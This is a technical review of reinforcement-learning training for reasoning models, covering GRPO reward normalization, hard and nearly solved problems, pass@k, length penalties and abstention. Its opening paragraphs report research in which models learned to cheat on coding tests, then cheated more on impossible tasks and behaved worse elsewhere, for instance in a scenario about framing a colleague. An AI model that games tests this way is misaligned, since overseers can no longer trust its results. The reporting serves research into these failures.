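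As cheating became common, the models also behaved worse in tests unrelated to programming, such as a scenario in which an AI assistant could frame a colleague for misconduct. In runs where the models never learned to cheat, their behaviour in these tests did not worsen. When Jose and Stastny added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still learned to cheat but did not become more misaligned elsewhere. Training the model beforehand on documents that described cheating as acceptable did not give the same protection.

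Models that learn to cheat on tasks that allow it can also start cheating more on impossible tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding environments with exploitable weaknesses, then tested it on separate, impossible problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. Its cheating rate on one set of these problems rose from 3% to 38%. The researchers had also trained versions of the model to follow a written set of principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, but those versions still learned to cheat.

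### When a hard problem is worth training on

The same studies also contain evidence that hard problems can help. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the researchers started with problems the model had solved within four attempts, then added those it had solved within eight but not within four. The average score of the 1.5B model rose from 34.86 to 38.08, and that of the 7B model from 44.72 to 47.64. Part of each gain came from two or three extra AIME questions, but scores on AMC and OlympiadBench also rose, so the rare successes appear to have been useful overall.

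Chen and colleagues found a similar result for about half of the initially hard problems that yielded correct answers in every run. On those problems, training raised both the pass rate and the quality of the reasoning. They differed from the unlearnable half in the reasoning behind the correct answers and in how well that reasoning carried over to other problems.

Rewriting a hard problem can sometimes make it easier to learn from. The researchers studying sample difficulty reversed hard problems by supplying the original answer and asking for one of the numbers in the question. One original problem defines a quadratic equation with constant term 2, builds a second equation from its roots, and asks for a coefficient q of the second. A rewritten version states that q is 9/2 and asks for the constant term of the first. The 1.5B model averaged 36.9 after training on such rewrites, compared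 with 31.9 after training on the original hard problems. However, each number in a problem produced up to two new questions, so the model also had more material to learn from.

These results help explain why giving hard problems more weight can look good in theory. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dividing by the standard deviation helped the hardest problems most, but the simulation was built so that every success was genuine. In real training, the extra weight also goes to lucky guesses, answer-key errors and cheats. Filtering out never-solved problems doesn't remove these false successes.

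### Whether the division makes false successes worse

Among these studies, only Wang and colleagues trained models both with and without division by the standard deviation. They tested the models on four benchmarks with a small set of possible answers and four with open answers. If the division trains models to guess, removing it should help most on the first four, where guessing is easiest.

The table shows results for Wang and colleagues' half-billion-parameter model, trained with groups of 16. The second column gives the weight of a group with one correct answer relative to an evenly split group. SignBalance, their own method, gives every correct answer the same advantage and scales the negative advantages so that they sum to zero across the group.

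| Method | Relative weight of a lone success | Small answer sets | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48% | 38.5% | 30.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | 23% | 38.6% | 29.9% |
| RLOO | 23% | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| PPO | No groups | 39.2% | 28.9% |
| SignBalance | 12.5% | 43.1% | 30.1% |

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation halves the relative weight of a lone success, but accuracy on the guessable benchmarks rises by only 0.1 points with Dr. GRPO and 1.0 with RLOO. These two methods are nearly identical, so the gap between them is a rough measure of noise. PPO, which doesn't use a group mean, falls between them. The comparison gives no clear sign that either the group mean or the division encourages guessing.

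SignBalance does better, and its lead over GRPO lasted through most of training. But the gain could come from the extra weight it puts on nearly solved problems rather than from how it weights lone successes. Substituting its advantages into the group update gives a multiplier proportional to k/G, the share of correct answers, so a group with 15 correct answers out of 16 counts almost twice as much as one with 8. A cruder variant that gave every correct answer +2.5 and every wrong answer −1 also beat GRPO on the guessable benchmarks, at 41.3%, despite its large advantage for each success.

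Some of the benchmarks are also small. The SAT mathematics scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test has 64 questions and that SignBalance's six-point lead there is a difference of four questions. With a three-billion-parameter model and a different set of benchmarks, SignBalance's overall lead over GRPO was about one point.

The claim that normalization worsens shortcuts and cheating is therefore still an inference from the formula. A direct test would train the same model with and without the division on tasks with known shortcuts, and measure how quickly each version learned to use the shortcuts.

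## What already-solved problems go on teaching

A model gets no reward signal from a problem it solves in every attempt, but it still gets one occasionally from a problem it solves 99% of the time. At that pass rate, with groups of eight attempts, 92.3% of groups are all correct, and nearly all of the signal comes from the 7.5% that contain exactly one failure. At a pass rate of 95%, about a third of groups contain at least one failure.

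### One failure among seven successes

In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong answer −2.65. The seven positive advantages add up to 2.65, so the wrong answer counts as much as all the correct ones together.

A method that only subtracts the mean gives each success +0.125 and the failure −0.875, and so does PPO if its value estimate is 0.875. The failure's advantage is still seven times as large as a success's, so this imbalance comes from subtracting an average reward, not from dividing by the standard deviation. As with a lone success, the division only gives the whole group more weight relative to evenly split groups.

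### What the penalty can do

At best, the penalty removes a real error. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the odd primes below 30, of which there are nine. A failed attempt listed the primes correctly, then left out 29 and answered eight. Making that omission less likely would help the model. But every token in the attempt gets the same negative advantage, so training also discourages the correct list of primes.

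The penalty can also suppress a sound but unusual approach. Suppose the seven successful attempts use algebra, while the failed one uses a geometric argument that is valid until an error in the last line. The method is then the clearest difference between the failed attempt and the others, so training makes the geometric approach less likely along with the error.

Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers, and the better the model gets at a problem, the more likely a rejection is to be a mistake. Suppose a verifier rejects 2% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. On a problem with a true pass rate of 99%, about two thirds of the answers it rejects are correct. At a true pass rate of 50%, only about 2% are.

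### When correct answers lose probability too

Penalizing a wrong answer can even make correct answers less likely if they share text with it. Deng and colleagues tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers per question and kept only the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they reset the model, made one GRPO update on that question alone, and measured the change in the average log-probability of its correct answers. On some questions the correct answers gained very little, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the correct answers lost probability on a substantial share of questions.

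The researchers then repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero. Correct answers gained much more, often several times more on the questions where GRPO had achieved least. The penalties on failed answers had therefore been holding the correct ones back. On the questions where GRPO had achieved least, the failed answers were often nearly correct, or had the right answer in the wrong format.

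Deng and colleagues explain this through the model's internal representations. When a failed attempt and a correct one contain similar passages, lowering the probability of the failed attempt also lowers that of the correct one. A score based on this similarity identified six of the ten questions with the smallest gains for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with about two expected by chance.

However, removing all penalties lowered the fully trained model's average on five mathematics benchmarks to 39.8%, from 41.1% under ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the most damaging tokens, such as "odd" and "prime" in the counting problem, raised the average to 41.9%. A three-billion-parameter model improved from 33.9% to 36.3%, but that gain amounts to about six more correct answers on two small competition tests, and its scores on two larger benchmarks fell.

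The experiment isolates the effect of negative advantages, but all its GRPO runs divided by σ, and it pools groups that have a single failure with other mixed groups. For one small update on one question, dividing by σ only changes the size of the step. It can make a drop in the probability of correct answers larger but, to a first approximation, cannot cause one.

Penalties may also help preserve variety. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a Gemma model to call software functions. During training, they measured whether the updates from positive and negative advantages moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end. The updates from positive advantages did, and those from negative advantages largely cancelled that movement. They consider this consistent with continued exploration, although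 it doesn't show that the model found better answers. One of their variants strengthens penalties as all-correct groups become more common.

### Pass@k and the cost of long training

Accuracy on a single attempt can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems at all. To detect this, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p,

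pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. At large k, even a small pass rate gives a high pass@k. A problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts has a pass@256 of 99.4%.

Suppose a model has pass rates of 50% and 2% on two problems, and training changes them to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem. The share of problems with seven or eight successes rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on the MATH-500 test stayed at about 72%. Over the same 15 epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks,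 MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The final scores on the harder benchmarks match those listed for REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient that uses a running average of rewards as its baseline. It has no group normalization, so even an all-correct group can produce an update. The researchers also trained the model with GRPO:

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
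|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| REINFORCE | 75.5% | 92.0% | 10.4% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |

Both methods improved pass@1 and reduced pass@256, so neither the group mean nor the division is necessary for the drop in pass@256. The table can't show whether either makes the drop larger, because each method had only one run and the AIME gap between them is a single question.

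A correctness-only reward can narrow the range of answers a model gives because every correct answer earns the same reward. Suppose the model writes correct answer A with probability 0.90, another correct answer B with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. A appears 18 times as often as B, so training reinforces it 18 times as often, and its lead over B grows. The model can still solve this problem with A, but it may fail on another problem that only B's method would solve.

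Across AIME 2025, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, the original model solved 711 problems at least once in 256 attempts. After training, it failed all 256 attempts on 152 of them and solved 38 of the 265 problems it had never solved before. Some of these changes are chance, since a problem solved once in 256 attempts may easily go unsolved the next time. But the original model had solved 32 of those 152 problems at least five times. If the pass rate had not changed, five successes in 512 attempts would all fall in the first 256 only about 3% of the time.

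Chen, Zheng and colleagues also trained on one kind of group at a time. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 on the harder benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Unlike GRPO, these runs produced a training signal from groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, so they don't show how GRPO would behave with the same selection.

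Stopping training early recovers some of the lost variety but lowers single-attempt accuracy. With a method that reduces the weight of correct answers, stopping after five epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

### Whether mastered problems are forgotten

Once all attempts at a problem succeed, the reward signal does nothing to stop updates made for other problems from undoing that success. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 attempts per problem. When they retried fully solved problems one training step later, average accuracy had fallen from 100% to about 95%, which they attribute to the model drifting.

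Luck could explain much of the drop. Some problems solved in all 16 attempts have true pass rates below 100% and succeeded every time by chance. If all pass rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected pass rate after 16 successes would be 17/18, or 94.4%, even without any forgetting. Real pass rates cluster near 0 and 1, which would make the expected drop smaller, so luck may not explain all of it.

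The same caution applies to a result in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026). Qin, Yang and colleagues retested problems that a vision-language model had once mastered, and 269 of 1,275 retests (21%) included both successes and failures. A problem with a constant pass rate of 97% would produce mixed results about as often in groups of eight.

Their controlled comparison is stronger evidence. Starting from the same version of the model, they had it review the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below retention with immediate review. Luck affects both conditions equally, so the gap reflects forgetting, the benefit of extra practice, or both.

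Qin and colleagues turned this into a training method called ReMind, which works as follows:

1. When all attempts at a problem succeed, add it to a review queue with a probability of 25%.
2. Every fifth training step, fill a tenth of the batch from the queue and generate new answers.
3. Remove a problem from the queue if all the new answers are correct. Otherwise, train on the mixed group and put the problem at the back of the queue.

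Reviews make up about 2% of ReMind's training problems, and the number of answers per step stays the same. ReMind raised average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.3% with GRPO to 64.1%, and three further runs gave almost the same result. Reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems at the same rate reached 62.9%. Much of the gain therefore came from repetition rather than from tracking which problems the model had mastered.

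Liao and colleagues instead limit how far the model can drift. For all-correct groups, they add a penalty when the probability of a token changes by more than about 1% from its value before the update. They also give every problem with a pass rate above 50% the same weight as an evenly split group. For seven successes and one failure, that would change the failure's advantage from −2.65 to −4. They compared both changes with DAPO:

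| Training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0% | 30.8% | 84.4% |
| Extra weight only | 40.4% | 31.7% | 84.1% |
| Drift penalty only | 44.2% | 33.8% | 86.3% |
| Both | 44.6% | 33.3% | 86.6% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the drift penalty. The extra weight adds to the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, but on its own it hardly changed accuracy. This suggests that removing the division might not matter much for nearly solved problems either, but Liao and colleagues didn't test that.

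Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch carries a different risk, which *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) examined in PPO. Once the model has nearly fit its training set, most advantages are close to zero, so dividing by their small spread amplifies noise. Removing the division left the training reward about the same and improved results on AIME 2025. GRPO's division within each group largely avoids this problem when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

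### Starting from a failed attempt

Trainers can also make nearly solved problems harder. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give the model the opening of one of its own failed attempts and have it continue from there. To get a correct answer, the model has to notice the mistake and recover.

Researchers sampled 128 answers to each MATH training problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The model solved 2,455 problems every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. For each of these 2,147 problems, they cut one failed answer off at nine different points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and kept the opening from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%. At a 95% pass rate, all 16 answers in a group get the same reward 44% of the time, but at 50% this almost never happens.

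| Training data | Average on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All MATH training problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| The same problems, starting from failed attempts | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

The nearly solved problems were almost useless for training in their original form, but they worked as well as new ones once the model started from the openings of its own failed answers. Cutting every failed answer at half its length worked nearly as well, at 44.3%, and doesn't require measuring the success rate from each opening. Collecting new failures from the improved model and training again raised the average to 45.0%.

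The trained model was better at recovering from errors but benefited less from a good start. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. The first 30% of a correct answer raised its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original.

All these runs used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the gains from failed openings don't depend on that division. GRPO would give the rare failures in the unmodified problems more weight relative to evenly split groups, but a dataset made up entirely of nearly solved problems has few such groups.

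## How much effort a model spends on problems it cannot solve

Trainers often add a second reward to the one for correctness, such as a bonus for brevity, for a required format or for signs of progress. When every answer to a problem is wrong, they all get the same correctness score, so only the second reward determines which answers training favours. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives even a tiny difference in that reward as much weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

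### A small penalty at full size

Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, and one of them loses 0.01 for being too long. The mean reward is −0.00125, which leaves the long answer with −0.00875 and each of the others with +0.00125. The standard deviation is 0.0033. Dividing by it gives the long answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, exactly what GRPO gives one wrong answer and seven correct ones. A larger penalty changes nothing, because the numerator and the denominator grow together:

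| Penalty for the long answer | Its advantage, mean-only | Its advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.00875 | −2.65 |
| 0.1 | −0.0875 | −2.65 |
| 1 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

The small constant that some implementations add to the denominator hardly helps. With a constant of 0.0001, the first GRPO value becomes −2.57.

In an evenly split group, the same 0.01 penalty would separate a long wrong answer from the other wrong answers by only 0.02. In the all-fail group the gap is 3.02, about 150 times as large. Choosing a small penalty so that correctness always comes first therefore works only in mixed groups.

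The same thing happens when every answer is correct. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight correct answers, one of which has a slightly lower length score. That answer's normalized score is −2.47 whether the difference is 0.01 or 0.5. It differs from −2.65 only because *CONCUR* uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by seven instead of eight. For a difference d, the answer is 7d/8 below the mean and the sample standard deviation is d/√8, so the normalized score is −7/√8 ≈ −2.47.

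Leng and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, with a length reward for each. They used GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. Near the end of training, every answer was correct in 16% of the mathematics groups, so only the length reward distinguished those answers. Removing the length rewards, along with a quality score used for writing, raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. This controlled comparison of rewards doesn't isolate the effect of the division step in normalization, because both runs used it and the length reward also affected mixed groups.

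Their own method gives all fully correct answers in a group the same length score but keeps the difference in length score between correct and wrong answers. Solved problems therefore give no signal about length, however small or large the raw differences are.

### What a length penalty teaches

Many length penalties grow with the number of tokens. If the reward is correctness minus β times the length L, the advantages in an all-fail group are

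Aᵢ = −β(Lᵢ − mean(L)) / (β · std(L)) = −(Lᵢ − mean(L)) / std(L)

The strength of the length penalty, β, cancels out during normalization. Training makes shorter-than-average answers more likely and longer ones less likely, so the model learns to give up sooner. This saves effort on impossible problems, but it can also teach the model to stop before it would have solved a hard one. A one-line guess and a one-line "I don't know" earn the same reward, so the penalty doesn't encourage the model to admit failure. The trainer would have to reward abstention itself to do that.

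When every solution in a group is correct, the same formula favours the shortest ones. In this case the penalty mostly has the effect trainers intend, but it can also remove checks the model would need on harder problems.

Subtracting the group mean can penalize correct answers even without the division. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the model Metis-1.6, describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer, 0.5 for a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a group of three short correct answers, three long correct ones and two wrong ones, the mean reward is 0.5625, so each long correct answer has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

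The report proves that if half the correct answers are short, the long correct ones get negative advantages whenever more than two thirds of the group is correct. It scales advantages over the whole batch, so the cause is the length reward combined with subtracting the group mean. The report fixes this by raising any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Short correct answers are still rewarded and wrong answers are still penalized, but long correct answers are no longer penalized for their length.

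The effect of shorter answers on accuracy depends on the problem. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the best penalized version scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of their four mathematics benchmarks, the same model kept improving with longer answers, from 13.3% at the shortest setting to 21.5% at the longest.

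Longer responses made the model's most common answer correct more often on the easier benchmarks, but they also made individual attempts vary more. Past a certain length, the added variation cancelled the gain. The training runs were controlled, but they didn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation or measure effort on impossible problems separately.

### Switching the penalty off when every answer fails

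Researchers have designed length rewards that treat failed answers very differently:

- RLOO-LP, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues tested, applies the penalty only to correct answers. All-fail groups therefore give no signal about length.
- The length reward in *CONCUR* has the same effect for mathematics, because a wrong answer's length score is always 0.
- *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) proposes to drop the penalty when the share of correct answers falls below a threshold, or to keep only DAPO's penalty for overlong answers. The aim is to preserve the model's ability to solve hard problems.
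- *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) sets the length reward to 0 for wrong answers but scores any answer that exceeds the maximum length at −1. If one of eight failed answers runs over the limit, the standard GRPO formula gives it −2.65.
- *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) relaxes its penalty on hard problems, but only for correct answers. Wrong answers that come close to the maximum length always get the full penalty.
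- *ERR+* (2026) withholds the bonus for brevity from wrong answers but still penalizes those that are longer than the group average, so length alone ranks an all-fail group.

Normalization can undo a reduction in the penalty on hard problems. ALP, another method in Nohara and colleagues' comparison, multiplies the penalty by the model's accuracy on the problem, with a minimum factor of 1/G. With 16 answers, the penalty on an always-failed problem is a sixteenth of the maximum. But when every answer fails, only the penalty varies between them, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shared factor and restores the penalty to full size. Dynamic sampling prevents this only if it discards groups by counting correct answers, as DAPO does, rather than by comparing total rewards.

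*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared two length rewards that differed only in whether they applied to correct answers or to all answers. Rewarding only correct answers gave higher average accuracy and notably shorter answers. The paper's explanation is that rewarding short wrong answers makes them look about as good as long correct ones, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers. The comparison covers overall length and accuracy, so it doesn't show how long the model keeps working on problems it always fails.

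There is also some evidence that training should keep penalizing long wrong answers. Nohara and colleagues tried a method that generates 16 answers and trains only on the eight shortest. They expected shorter answers, but the average length grew more than in ordinary training. They suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers from which the model would have learned not to ramble.

### A prediction reward that drove success to zero

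The clearest test of the division is an experiment whose second reward was unrelated to length. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps and earned 10 points for success or 0 for failure. At each step the model also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A program scored the prediction, and the model received a tenth of the change in that score since the previous step as its second reward.

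These changes add up to the last prediction score minus the first, so the prediction reward could alter an episode's total by no more than 0.1, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Early in training, however, most groups contained only failures, so the differences in their rewards came mainly from the predictions. (The model also lost up to 0.1 for invalid actions.) GRPO divided these differences by their standard deviation, which turned them into large advantages.

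The software treated every step as a separate sample and normalized up to 200 of them together. An advantage can reach about 14 in a pool of that size, compared with 2.65 in a group of eight. Wang measured values of 5 to 9, whereas the same rewards gave about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation. Varying the prediction reward's coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1 made no systematic difference, and the model failed at every setting.

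The model learned to seek situations that it could predict. It solved fewer tasks as a result, which produced more all-fail groups and strengthened the same pressure. In the end its predictions were perfect, it used all 50 steps of every episode, and it completed no tasks. This happened with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for the four-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six validation checks:

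| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| The same, with the division but without all-fail groups | 39.6% |
| Neither the prediction reward nor the division | 52.6% |

The second and third runs differed only in the division, so the experiment shows that the collapse required the division. The group mean alone did no visible harm, and neither did the prediction reward at its natural size, though it brought no benefit. Discarding all-fail groups prevented the collapse but left the success rate about ten points below the baseline. Most of these figures come from single runs, but their standard error of about 3.4 points is far too small to explain the fall to 1%.

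Another control replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that had the same spread but that the model could not influence. Success fell to 23.4% but never to zero. Amplified noise is therefore harmful in itself, and a signal the model can exploit is worse. Removing the division no longer helped once the model had collapsed, and the model failed every task in the next 11 checks.

The division may even have hurt the baseline. In a separate test on 140 tasks, the run with neither prediction reward nor division completed 57.9%, against 42.9% for ordinary GRPO with the same random seed. The penalty for invalid actions might explain this, since GRPO also amplifies that penalty in groups where every attempt fails. The division had much smaller effects in the mathematics experiments, which used a single right-or-wrong reward and so had no second reward to amplify.

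### Why long wrong answers can be cheap

The original GRPO objective contains an opposite pressure, towards longer failures. It averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Leaving out clipping and the drift penalty, the update is

g = (1/G) · Σᵢ (Aᵢ / |yᵢ|) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer yᵢ. In an evenly split group, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. A wrong answer of 500 tokens gets a push of −0.002 per token, and one of 5,000 tokens gets only −0.0002. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers ten times as strongly as long ones. For correct answers the same rule favours short ones.

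When the reward depends only on correctness, group-relative normalization has no effect on groups in which every attempt fails. So if it makes a model ramble on impossible problems, the model must have learned the habit from other problems, where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Answer length levelled off under Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on the benchmarks were substantially shorter. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the averaging over each answer's tokens. The averaging is the more likely cause of the extra length, because the division scales every advantage in a group by the same factor and so cannot favour a long wrong answer over a short one in the same group.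 The division could still affect length by changing which problems count most.

This bias can also arise without the group comparison. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

Nohara and colleagues ran a better test of the averaging. They kept the division and compared GRPO's rule with DAPO's, which gives every token in a group the same weight. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO's rule left wrong answers much longer than correct ones and made training unstable. With a DeepSeek model that already reasoned at length, training was stable under both rules. They attribute the difference between the models to how much answers to the same problem varied in length. Relative to the average length, the spread was more than twice as large for the Qwen model, so the averaging produced more unequal weights.

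Other measured differences are small:

| Comparison | Average length of wrong answers, in tokens |
|---|---|
| *R²PO* (2026), GSM8K | 281 before GRPO, 295 after 100 steps |
| *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), 3B model, AIME 2025 | 748 with GRPO, 739 with a stronger penalty on long failures |
| *AMIR-GRPO*, 7B model, AMC 2023 | 781 with GRPO, 759 with a stronger penalty on long failures |

In the first comparison, only wrong answers got longer, while correct ones stayed at 212 tokens. But this result is based on the failures among only 100 questions, and neither paper tested removing the averaging without other changes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance within a step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

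If every token has equal weight, GRPO has no built-in preference for length. *Cliff* (2026) proves this by adding up the advantages of all the tokens in a group. With k correct answers out of G, the total is

Σᵢ Aᵢ|yᵢ| = √(k(G − k)) · (L_correct − L_wrong)

where L_correct and L_wrong are the average lengths of correct and wrong answers. The total is positive, and training favours longer answers, only if correct answers are already longer than wrong ones. If wrong answers are longer, training pushes towards brevity. The division by the standard deviation changes the size of this pressure but not its direction.

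### How long finished models work on problems they fail

Tests of finished models show how much effort they spend, but not which part of their training caused it. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, gave recent models 113 mathematics problems, most of which nobody had solved. All seven models for which they compare lengths used more tokens when they failed:

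| Model | Average tokens, solved | Average tokens, failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 18,400 | 39,900 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30,100 | 40,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43,800 | 82,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16,300 | 23,100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24,700 | 63,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18,200 | 62,100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43,500 | 59,200 |

Five of the seven models solved three problems or fewer, so their averages for solved problems are based on very little data. The solved problems were also mostly easier ones with known solutions, so the extra tokens spent on unsolved problems may only reflect their difficulty. In the open-weight models' reasoning, failed attempts contained more exploration of new approaches, while successful attempts contained more planning and checking.

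*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) found a larger gap when Claude Opus 4.6 translated material from a logic textbook into a formal language. The model's median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its median success. On the difficult Korean questions of *KAIO* (2025), however, most models showed no detectable difference in token use between right and wrong answers. GPT-5 used fewer tokens when it was wrong, averaging 5,532 against 8,807 when it was right, and Qwen3-32B showed a similar gap.

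When a problem is missing a premise, more calculation cannot supply it, yet models often keep going. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they tend to notice the gap early, then repeatedly doubt themselves and speculate about what the user meant. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model used an average of 3,670 tokens on grade-school problems with missing premises and got 31% right. A model trained to ask the user for the missing information used 1,150 tokens and got 59% right. Both models' results come from conversations with eight study participants.

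Training on such problems can change how much effort a model spends elsewhere. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to questions with missing premises, then tested two models on 450 hard but answerable mathematics problems. Both wrote shorter answers and spent less time on unproductive hesitation, without losing the ability to solve hard problems. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose slightly, from 86.4% to 86.9% (two problems) for a Qwen model and from 76.7% to 77.8% (five problems) for a DeepSeek model. Because the comparison is between models before and after training, it doesn't separate the effect of the missing premises from that of reinforcement learning in general. It also doesn't test the effect of the group mean or the division used in reward normalization.

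## Why models trained only on correctness stop saying "I don't know"

A correctness-only reward scores "I don't know" as 0, the same as a wrong answer. Yet models trained with it often stop abstaining while they keep giving wrong answers. This happens because wrong answers have much more in common with correct answers than abstentions do.

### The advantage of an abstention

In a mixed group with k correct answers out of G, an abstention gets the same advantage as a wrong answer. That is −k/G if the method only subtracts the mean, and −√(k/(G − k)) under GRPO. For groups of eight:

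| Correct answers in the group | Abstention's advantage, mean-only | Abstention's advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation roughly triples an abstention's negative advantage when one or seven of eight answers are correct, and doubles it when four are, but it scales the negative advantage of wrong answers by the same factor. PPO with an accurate value estimate gives an abstention an advantage of −p, where p is the pass rate, so it also discourages abstention on any problem the model sometimes solves.

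An abstention never gets a positive advantage. The penalty for abstaining is largest on problems that the model nearly always solves, where abstaining is a mistake. On problems the model cannot solve, abstaining is the best response available, but its advantage is zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that in GRPO training on grade-school mathematics, declining to answer receives no reward signal. That is true when every response in the group fails, but in mixed groups the signal is negative.

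### Why attempts win

Suppose a group contains two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The mean reward is 0.25, so a mean-only method gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and everything else −0.25. The six attempts, right and wrong together, have an average advantage of +0.083, compared with −0.25 for the abstentions. The gap of 0.33 equals the share of attempts that were correct. Under GRPO the gap is 0.77.

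Correct and wrong attempts both work through the problem and commit to an answer. When training reinforces the correct ones, it also reinforces committing, which pushes up the probability of wrong attempts but not of abstentions.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, model this choice as a gate that lets the model answer with probability s. They study rewards that penalize errors, but setting their penalty to zero gives the correctness-only case. If an attempt is correct with probability q, the expected reward is s · q. With v as the log-odds of answering, its gradient is

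d(s · q)/dv = s(1 − s) · q

The expected gain from answering rather than abstaining is positive whenever the model has some chance of being right and zero on an impossible problem, so the reward never pushes the model towards abstaining.

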